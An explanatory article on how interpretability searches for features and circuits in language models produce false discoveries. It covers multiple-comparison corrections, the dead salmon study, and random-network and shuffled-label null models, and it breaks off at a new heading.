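# Controlling false discoveries when searching model internals for meaningful patterns

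## What is searched for inside a model, and what a false discovery is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Its automated tools search a network for features, which are directions in its internal activity that represent a concept, and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour. One search can go through tens of thousands of candidate features, and there are vastly more possible circuits. Some candidates will look meaningful when they aren't. Statisticians call these false discoveries, and fields such as genetics and brain imaging faced them long before interpretability did. Because a search nearly always returns something, an auditor inspecting a model to find out whether people can trust it has to decide how much of the result to believe.

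### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The heads work in parallel and move information between token positions, while the MLP layer works on each position separately. The heads and MLP layers are the model's components.

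*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how components pass information to one another. Each position has a residual stream, the running sum of the token's original vector and everything components have added to it so far. A component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, the model turns the final contents of the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token.

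Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one component's contribution, or swap in a different one, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Most of the experiments below depend on this. Many of them use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers with 12 heads each, and a stream 768 numbers wide. It is tiny by present standards, so experiments on it take little compute.

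### Latents

Looking for features in single neurons mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that the features overlap.

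A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull them apart again. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector z with d numbers, it first computes a longer vector h with m numbers:

h = ReLU(zW + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m entries of h belongs to one latent, and its value is how strongly that latent is active on this token. A second set of weights then rebuilds the original activation:

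ẑ = hV + c

Each row of V is the direction that one latent adds to the stream. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in h, so that most latents stay at zero most of the time. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary has many more latents than the input has dimensions. For example, a widely used SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions, or 32 per dimension.

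The training objective rewards faithful reconstruction from few latents and includes no measure of meaning. Researchers hope that latents which do this well will also correspond to concepts people recognise, and often they seem to. But a latent is only a candidate feature, and a label such as "sycophantic praise" is a hypothesis about it.

A typical search starts from a question about behaviour, such as why a model fails on some prompts. An auditor runs a few hundred prompts, sorts them into failures and successes, records how active every latent was on each prompt, and looks for latents whose average activity differs between the two groups. With the SAE above, this one experiment involves 24,576 comparisons.

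### Circuits

The standard test case for circuits is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the right next word after "After Mary and John reached the shop, John passed a drink to" is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads that roughly follows this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, some steer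 attention away from it, and a group they called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing an internal activation to see how the output changes. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but they found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's usual average value. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and keeps most of the rest.

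Researchers can also use ablation to grade a whole circuit. They ablate the heads outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's. The closeness of the match is the circuit's faithfulness. The IOI circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance.

Activation patching is a more targeted tool. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first is a clean run on the original prompt, and the second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task needs, such as the IOI sentence with other names. In the third, the researcher repeats one of these runs with one component's activation copied from the other, and lets everything downstream recompute. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary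 for the behaviour, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore it.

Doing this by hand takes months, so researchers automated it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the model as a graph with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards:

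1. Take an edge and replace what flows along it with the activation from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model.
3. If the change is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go on to the next edge, and stop when none are left.

Later methods estimate the score of every edge from gradients, which is much faster, but they follow similar steps. They score the edges, keep those above a threshold, and check how faithful the remaining subgraph is. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

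That result is encouraging, though it comes from a circuit people already knew. An auditor who doesn't know the answer should worry about the number of candidates. A graph with 32,000 edges has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subsets of edges, a number with 9,633 digits. Also, τ is not an error rate, because an edge's score measures how large its effect was on these prompts, not how often an edge that has no real role would reach the same score.

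### One test, and thousands of tests

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is nothing to find, such as "this latent is equally active, on average, on failures and on successes". The analyst then computes a test statistic, such as the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The analyst should fix a cut-off α beforehand, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below α, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a discovery.

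The same scheme applies to circuits. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compare a circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly drawn circuits. A null hypothesis might then be that the candidate circuit is no more faithful than most random ones.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also depends on every other assumption behind the test, including that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. A search that sorts 24,576 latents by p-value and shows the top ten violates that assumption.

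A Type I error is a false alarm, which has probability α when the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error is a miss. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, so it equals one minus the probability of a miss. Power rises with the size of the effect and the number of prompts, and falls as α gets smaller.

Suppose that none of the 24,576 latents carries any signal about failure, and the auditor tests each at 0.05. On average, the auditor will make 24,576 × 0.05, or about 1,229, discoveries, all of them false. Some of their labels will seem to make sense, as a few in any list of 1,229 would. Much smaller searches also produce false discoveries. If m tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. At α = 0.05, that is 40 per cent for ten tests and 99.4 per cent for 100.

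The probability of reporting one or more false discoveries in a family of tests is the family-wise error rate (FWER). The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m hypotheses at level α/m to keep the FWER at or below α. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and m false alarms with probability at most α/m each add up to at most α. The tests don't need to be independent, which matters because latents that respond to similar text have correlated activations. Shi and colleagues use the correction when they test each edge of a circuit to see whether the circuit needs it.

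The correction reduces the power to detect real differences. For 24,576 latents, the corrected cut-off is 0.05/24,576, or about two in a million. If a latent really is more active on failures by three standard errors, and the noise is normally distributed, an ordinary two-sided test at 0.05 would detect it about 85 per cent of the time, but a test at the corrected cut-off would detect it only about 4 per cent of the time. An auditor looking for signs of danger may not want to miss that many real differences to keep false ones off the list.

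Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false discoveries among all reported discoveries. An analyst who holds the FDR at 5 per cent and reports 100 latents should expect around five to be false, which may be acceptable if someone is going to check each one anyway. When every null hypothesis is true, any discovery is false, so the false share is one if anything is reported and zero otherwise. Its expected value is then the probability of reporting something, which makes the FDR equal to the FWER. When some effects are real, the FDR is smaller, so a method that controls only the FDR can be more lenient.

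The FDR is easy to confuse with α, but the two can be very different. Suppose 100 of the 24,576 latents carry a real signal, and the test has 80 per cent power at α = 0.05. It would flag about 80 of the real ones and about 1,224 of the other 24,476. About 94 per cent of the flagged latents would then be false discoveries, even though each test has a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent.

### The dead salmon

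The standard warning about false discoveries comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a response to a task. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

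Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, using a then-common threshold of p < 0.001 and at least three voxels per cluster. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. About eight voxels in a volume that size would fall below 0.001 by chance alone. Sixteen is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and so false alarms come in clumps. When they repeated the analysis controlling the FDR, and again controlling the FWER, no voxel passed, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 0.25.

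In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues report that between 60 and 75 per cent of the brain-scan studies published in five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. Many of the others used a stricter fixed threshold plus a minimum cluster size, but simulations had shown that p < 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum yields "active" clusters in pure noise almost every time. A fixed cut-off does not adjust for how many places the analyst looked, and neither does the threshold τ in circuit discovery.

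They also thought the Bonferroni correction was too strict for brain scans, because voxel data is smooth and correlated, so there are effectively fewer independent tests than voxels. The correction is too strict for correlated latents for the same reason.

The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blogger, in *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, thought it had changed how researchers correct their scans. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) draw a parallel with AI, where several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They think the problem is harder in interpretability. A known statistical correction could fix the salmon result, but several incompatible explanations of a neural network may fit the same measurements equally well, and researchers can't choose between them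 by adjusting a threshold.

### Five ways a reported structure can be false

The fish is an example of only one kind of false discovery. A latent or circuit found by a search can be false in at least five ways, and correcting for multiple tests directly addresses only false discoveries that arise by chance.

A false discovery can arise by chance, when a latent has no relation to the behaviour and differs between failures and successes only because of the particular prompts used. The difference would usually vanish with new prompts. Correcting for multiple comparisons works here as long as m, the number of comparisons, counts everything the analyst looked at, including latents and settings that were tried and dropped without being reported. Even then, the correction does not fix an inflated effect size. Bennett and colleagues distinguish the multiple comparisons problem from the non-independence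 error, in which an analyst selects voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reports the correlation from the same data. The reported correlation will be too high because the selection favours voxels whose noise happened to strengthen it. The effect sizes of top-ranked latents are biased in the same way.

A confounded association is real, but something else explains it. Suppose that most of the failed prompts happen to mention money. Then every latent that responds to money will separate failures from successes, even if money has nothing to do with the failures. Correcting for multiple tests can't help, because it only requires stronger evidence that the difference exists, and it does. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes the problem worse by lowering the p-value further.

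A discovery can be false because the latent has no causal role in the behaviour in question. The latent may carry information that the model never uses for that behaviour, so its activity predicts the output without influencing it. Only an intervention such as ablation or patching can settle this, and a null result needs careful interpretation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, which normally did little, compensated. The name movers did contribute to the behaviour in the intact model, so an auditor who relied on that single ablation would have wrongly ruled them out.

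**Duplication** inflates the number of findings, even when each finding is sound. A dictionary can hold many latents that respond to the same thing, and a search will list every one, so a single fact about the model can look like twenty. Circuits can be duplicated too. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family for one task, copying a token that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens largely worked on each other's tokens, and in every model but the smallest a core of shared edges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The circuits did have different edges, which might have been mistaken for evidence that the models handle rare and common tokens separately. Makou and colleagues did not look for specialisation at individual token positions or inside components,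 so differences could still exist there. A Bonferroni correction does not remove duplicates, because copies of a real result are just as significant as the result itself.

A latent can have a **wrong label** even if it is real, causally active and the only one of its kind. People or language models usually write the label after looking at the few texts on which the latent is most active, and several labels can fit those texts. A latent labeled "deception" might respond to fiction, or to the word "secretly". The statistical test didn't involve the label, so even a tiny p-value is not evidence that the label is right.

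One structure can be false in several of these ways at once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) audited GPT-2 small on the IOI task and found that the latent most strongly associated with failure passed a strict correction for testing all 24,576 latents. However, the latent responded to the word "keys" in the prompts, was labeled as being about cryptography, and made no useful difference when removed.

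## The comparison that a real structure must beat

Whether a finding is surprising depends on what the same search would have found if the claimed structure were absent. Statisticians have formulas for this when the finding is a difference between two averages, but not for how well a language model's label for a latent would score by chance, or how well a classifier would do on the activations of a network that had learned nothing. So researchers build a null model, a version of the data or the network without the claimed structure, and run the search on that too. If the results are similar, the original finding is poor evidence for the structure.

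As Méloux and colleagues point out, interpretability is well placed for this compared with other sciences. Nobody can scramble the connections in a person's brain and scan it again, but anyone who has a network's weights can replace them with random numbers. Four null models are common:

| Null model | What stays the same | What it destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations, and how many prompts have each label | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry information about the label |
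| Random directions | The trained network and its activations | The choice of direction | This direction does better than an arbitrary one |
| Random weights | The architecture and the input text | Everything the network learned | Training contributed to the result |
| Trained embeddings under random blocks | The architecture, the input text and the learned token vectors | What the attention heads and MLP layers learned | The layers add something that the token vectors lack |

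The embeddings in the last row are the vectors a model starts from, one for each token in its vocabulary. A block is one layer's attention heads and MLP.

### Shuffling the data

Suppose a model failed on 60 of an auditor's 300 prompts, and one latent is much more active on the failures. To test it against shuffled labels, the auditor randomly reassigns the 60 failure labels among the 300 prompts, recomputes the difference in activity, and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the latent's activity is related to failure.

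Pattern mining, the search of large tables for items that tend to occur together, has used such tests for years. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, state the null hypothesis as exchangeability, which here means that every assignment of labels to prompts is equally likely. The test statistic can have any distribution, so the test also works for a new score that nobody has studied. Strictly, the conclusion covers only these 300 prompts, and it applies to others only as far as the 300 are representative.

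The hard part is deciding what to shuffle, and Hämäläinen and Webb warn that different schemes can lead to quite different conclusions about the same pattern. In the confounded case from earlier, most of the failed prompts happen to mention money. A free shuffle breaks the link between failure and everything else, including money, so any latent that responds to money will be more strongly associated with failure in the real data than in the shuffled data. The auditor could instead shuffle labels among the prompts that mention money, and separately among the rest. Every shuffled data set then has as many failures about money as the real one, so a latent that responds only to money has no advantage. This only works for confounders the auditor has thought of.

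Some claims don't involve labels. An auditor might suspect that three latents are parts of one concept because they are often active together. The data is then a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each latent, where 1 means the latent was active and 0 means it wasn't. Shuffling each column separately makes the test too easy to pass, because long prompts activate more latents than short ones, so almost any two latents will be active together more often in the real table than in the shuffled ones.

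A common solution in pattern mining is swap randomisation. The algorithm finds two rows and two columns where each row has a single 1, in different columns, and swaps them:

| | Before: latent A | Before: latent B | After: latent A | After: latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swaps don't change the row and column totals, so after many of them the table is random except that each latent is active as often, and each prompt activates as many latents, as before. If the three latents are active together more often in the real table than in nearly all the swapped ones, neither their frequency nor the length of the prompts can explain the excess.

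Hämäläinen and Webb note two limits. The columns must represent similar kinds of things, so that moving a 1 between them makes sense. This seems reasonable for latents from the same SAE, but not for a table that mixes latents with topics or authors. The table must also allow enough swaps. If one prompt activates latents A, B and C, another activates A and B, and a third activates only A, no swap is possible, so every "random" table is identical to the original and the p-value is 1, however real the pattern is.

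### Randomising the network

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. Comparing it with shuffled labels can't show where its information came from. Even a network with random weights turns different sentences into different activations, so a probe trained on them can learn something about the sentences and will legitimately beat shuffled labels.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrate this with a randomly initialised BERT, a 12-layer language model. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a probe did better than guessing. They didn't correct for multiple tests because they were imitating the salmon study, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. They worry more about effects that are large compared with chance but unremarkable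 compared with a random network, because no correction for multiple tests removes those.

Their remedy is a Monte Carlo test, meaning one that estimates a probability by random simulation:

1. Run the interpretability method on the trained network and record its score.
2. Build B networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights, and run the same method on each.
3. Count how many of the B scores are at least as good as the trained network's.
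4. Compute p = (1 + that count)/(B + 1).

The two added ones stand for the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more random draw, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks. It would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), in the top two with probability 2/(B + 1), and so on, as the formula gives. Without the ones, the p-value would be zero whenever no random network matched the trained one, which no finite simulation can justify. Hämäläinen and Webb give the same formula for shuffled data.

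Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing experiments. When the probes predicted the sentiment of a text, no layer of the trained BERT stood out from 20 random networks. When they predicted each word's part of speech, only the middle layers did. Words such as "awful" reveal a review's tone, and a random network preserves enough information about which words occurred for a probe to use them. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but any advantage its trained layers had was too small for this test to detect.

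Their third experiment concerned geography. Earlier researchers had found that a linear probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name, and some took this as a sign of an internal model of the world. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and compared it with versions that kept the trained embeddings but had random blocks. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was clear. So the model does learn to encode location beyond what its embeddings hold, but much of what a probe can read is already in the embeddings. Presumably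 they pick it up from the words that appear near place names in text.

The smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which only just passes at 0.05. Méloux and colleagues are right that the test is valid for any B and that 20 networks are enough for a single test at 0.05, but a search over 12 layers is 12 tests. A Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off to 0.05/12, or 1/240, so the auditor needs at least 239 random networks. With only 20, no layer can pass, however strongly it encodes the property. The revised version of the paper uses 100 random networks, but their minimum of 1/101 is still too large. The middle layers' success with parts of speech therefore can't have survived a Bonferroni correction based on these p-values.

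For geography, the trained network's reported Z-score in the final layers was about 25, meaning its result was about 25 standard deviations from the random average. If the random results follow a bell curve, the p-value is tiny. Even if they don't, Chebyshev's inequality puts the probability of a result that far from the mean at no more than 1 in 625, which would pass the corrected cut-off. That bound assumes the standard deviation is known, and here it is estimated from a modest number of networks, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for a gap this large to be due to chance.

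### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes look for a property that the researcher chose. An SAE comes up with its own candidates, and a language model then labels them, so there is more room for something plausible to appear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

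- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept, along with the matrix that produces the logits
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, which received a fresh random vector in place of each token every time the token occurred

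For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain each one from texts that activated it. To score an explanation, they marked tokens in other examples, some where the latent was active and some where it wasn't. Llama then used the explanation to pick out the correctly marked ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Latents can be explained even in a random network if its tokens have a fixed identity, but not in the control, a trained network whose tokens have none. The score seems to depend largely on whether a latent tracks particular tokens.

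Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't grow, because the latents responded to only one token or a handful. An explanation for such a latent, like "the word 'Tuesday'", is easy to write and verify, so it scores well. The average explanation score therefore doesn't reveal this difference between the latents in trained and random models.

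The paper's claim is limited to the scores. Its first version was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the later title shifts attention to the metrics. The paper states that SAEs may capture a great deal in trained models that isn't there in random ones. The overlap in scores also depends on model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, random versions scored relatively low, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that the scores did separate trained models from random ones.

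This result prompted Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) to add their own comparison to *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs from the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs from a random one, except on targeted probe perturbation. This test removes the latents for one concept and checks that only the probe for that concept loses accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into either result, because they designed most of their tests for comparing SAEs on the same model. For example, probes on the random model started from a much lower accuracy, which distorts a measure of how far accuracy falls.

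I don't think the two papers conflict.

Many SAEBench tests depend on how much information the model's activations contain about a concept, and a random model's activations contain less. An SAE can do badly on a random model simply because there is less to find, so a higher score on the trained model doesn't show how good the SAE is.

*The Signs Were Always There* (June 2026) reports a cleaner separation between trained and random models. Its method looks for features directly in a model's raw activation dimensions, without training an SAE. On trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, its detection scores were between 0.76 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. On random versions they were between 0.60 and 0.68. Of 175 features, none reached the method's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen and Gemma models, and 11 did in Mistral. A search without preset concepts returned a single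 "feature" from 600 attempts on the random models, a jumble that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between token embeddings that survive random processing. The gap is persuasive because it is wide and appears in all three models, but the control used only one random seed for each model. With B = 1, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/2, so the comparison isn't yet a significance test.

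### Random directions in a trained network

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so a gap between their results is hard to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder, which contains the latents' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, which computes each latent's activity, at random values, so that chance largely determined which texts activated a latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

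In the main comparisons, on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, fully trained SAEs did little better than the baselines. They should have won easily if the usual tests measured whether an SAE had learned the model's real features. Trained SAEs scored 0.90 against the baselines' 0.87 for interpretability, and 0.72 against 0.69 for predicting concepts from a few latents. They scored 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing, which involves, for example, making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The largest gap was in reconstruction, at 0.85 against 0.79.

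The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have plenty of room to learn. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with an initially unrelated direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Good scores from the fully frozen versions are therefore stronger evidence against the tests, because at least one half of the SAE learned nothing in those versions.

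Training time is an obstacle to turning such comparisons into p-values. Each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor. A corrected test over 12 layers requires 239 null runs, which would take about four months on that processor. Korznikov and colleagues used one random seed for most comparisons and three for a subset. This is enough to show that the tests discriminate poorly on average, but three runs are too few for an auditor to certify a particular latent.

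### When the method can fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that an intervention can also succeed on a random network if the method is flexible enough, even though changing the network and checking what happens ought to be safer than relying on a score.

They studied causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The algorithm is a set of variables computed from one another. For IOI, one variable might be which name occurs twice. The researcher learns an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the network's hidden state in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The test then goes as follows:

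1. Run the network on two prompts and apply the map to both hidden states.
2. In the first state, replace the coordinates for one variable with those from the second.
3. Undo the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give if that variable had taken its value from the second prompt.

The share of trials that pass is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Most researchers use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, some map will align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs leave different hidden states, and that the remaining layers can produce every possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's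 variables, and construct a new state from which the remaining layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

In practice, with non-linear maps, randomly initialised networks reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a task about whether pairs of items are equal, and randomly initialised Pythia models reached 100 per cent on IOI. The smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the IOI task, also aligned with the algorithm. A comparison with random networks exposes the problem, because if the trained network and all B random ones score 100 per cent, the Monte Carlo p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1.

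Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial result, but it also rules out information that the network encodes non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are encoded this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map may be. They found that simpler maps were enough as training went on, which suggests that an auditor could more usefully give the trained and random networks maps of the same complexity and see whether the trained network aligns with a simpler map than the random one does. Even if it does, an algorithm incompatible with the one tested might score just as well.

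### Structure inherited from the inputs

A good objection to using random networks as the standard is that, unlike the dead salmon, a random transformer still processes text, and text has structure. Heap and colleagues use a toy model to show how this structure can survive. Suppose each input vector x is a mixture of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that recovers z from the random layer has found real structure in the input.

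They also passed word vectors through a small random network and found that the outputs were easier to rebuild from a few latents than the inputs, so random layers may even sharpen such structure. They leave open which effect explains their main result. Either way, they accept that an SAE might be interpreting a random network faithfully, because the network does preserve which token it received. In an earlier comparison on chess games, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this may be because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily sparse in the game record, whereas in language a rare concept often comes with a rare word.

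Whether a probe must beat a random network depends on the claim being tested. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether someone with access to a model's activations could determine a user's nationality. If a probe can do it, there is a privacy problem even if a random network would leak the same thing, so shuffled labels are the right comparison. If the auditor instead claims that the model learned to work out nationality from indirect clues, a random network that does as well undermines the claim.

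Beating the untrained starting point is not sufficient either, because training changes more than the structure of interest. In the Pythia experiments, random models whose weights matched the trained model's in size resembled it more closely than the untrained starting point did, especially in how active the latents were overall. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this. If so, a result that beats only the untrained starting point may mostly reflect growth in the weights. Even a structure that clearly comes from training may play no part in the behaviour under audit.

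Méloux and colleagues recommend choosing a null model that fits the claim, and they list several more specific ones. Partially trained checkpoints can show when a structure appeared. A random rotation of the activations scrambles the individual dimensions but preserves all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe has the same information as before. Rotation is therefore a good null for a claim that particular neurons are special, but useless for the geography result. If the claim is that one block identifies which name occurs twice, the auditor can reinitialise only that block. Several of these nulls need no more than one extra pass through the model.

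## Correcting for a search over very many candidate patterns

A null model sets a standard for a single finding, but an auditor who reports the best of many candidates also has to account for the others. Testing the 24,576 latents of one SAE individually is a mild case. Several latents may matter only in combination, and a table with m columns has 2ᵐ possible sets of columns, which pattern miners call itemsets. For 24,576 latents, that number has 7,399 digits. There are even more possible circuits. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's graph, so the graph has 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs. Even the number of circuits with exactly 1,000 edges has more than 1,900 digits.

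A Bonferroni correction over a space this large rules out any discovery. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit had 300 prompts, of which 61 were failures. Suppose we apply Fisher's exact test to data of this size. If a pattern is active on k prompts, its p-value is the probability that k prompts drawn at random would include at least as many failures as those k do. The best possible pattern is active on every failure and no success, so its p-value is 1/C(300,61), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This p-value is more than 10⁻⁶⁵, but the corrected cut-off for all itemsets is below 10⁻⁷³⁹⁹, so even the best possible pattern would not be significant.

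### Counting what the search could have returned

The correction should account for every pattern the search tested, not only those it reports. Suppose an auditor ranks all 24,576 latents by p-value, keeps the top ten and tests them at 0.05/10, or 0.005. Even if no latent carries any signal, about 123 will have p-values below 0.005 by chance, so the top ten will usually all pass.

Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, found a subtler form of this mistake in STUCCO, a program that looks for differences between groups. STUCCO adjusts its significance cut-off for the number of patterns it tests, but it tests only patterns whose frequency already differs from the expected one by at least a set amount. These patterns are the most likely to pass, so dropping the others beforehand does not prevent flukes. Webb's rule is to correct for all the patterns the search chose from.

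Circuit searches make it easy to overlook the number of candidates because they return a single answer. ACDC deletes edges until one subgraph remains, but with different prompts it could have reached any of a vast number of others. Edge attribution patching, the gradient method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), keeps the k edges with the highest scores, so it also picks one subgraph from all those with k edges.

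The number of hypotheses to count depends on the claim. If the claim is that particular edges matter, there are 32,491 hypotheses, and the Bonferroni cut-off is about 1.5 in a million. If the claim is that the subgraph as a whole is unusually faithful, every subgraph the search could have returned counts as a hypothesis. The edge-by-edge count doesn't quite fit ACDC, because whether an edge survives depends on which edges ACDC has already deleted.

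One partial remedy is to divide the permitted error unevenly among the tests. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) gives simple patterns looser cut-offs than complex ones. Hämäläinen and Webb give a version in which each level of complexity gets an equal share of α, divided by the number of patterns at that level. Suppose the auditor tests single latents and pairs. There are 301,977,600 pairs, so one cut-off for everything would be 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With two layers, the cut-off is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for single latents, about 6,000 times looser, and 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for pairs, twice as strict. The FWER is still at most α, since the cut-offs over all the tests add up to α. But the auditor has to choose the layers before seeing the data, and the scheme only helps if the real patterns are simple. It would do little for circuits, which often have hundreds of edges.

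### Testing on prompts that the search never saw

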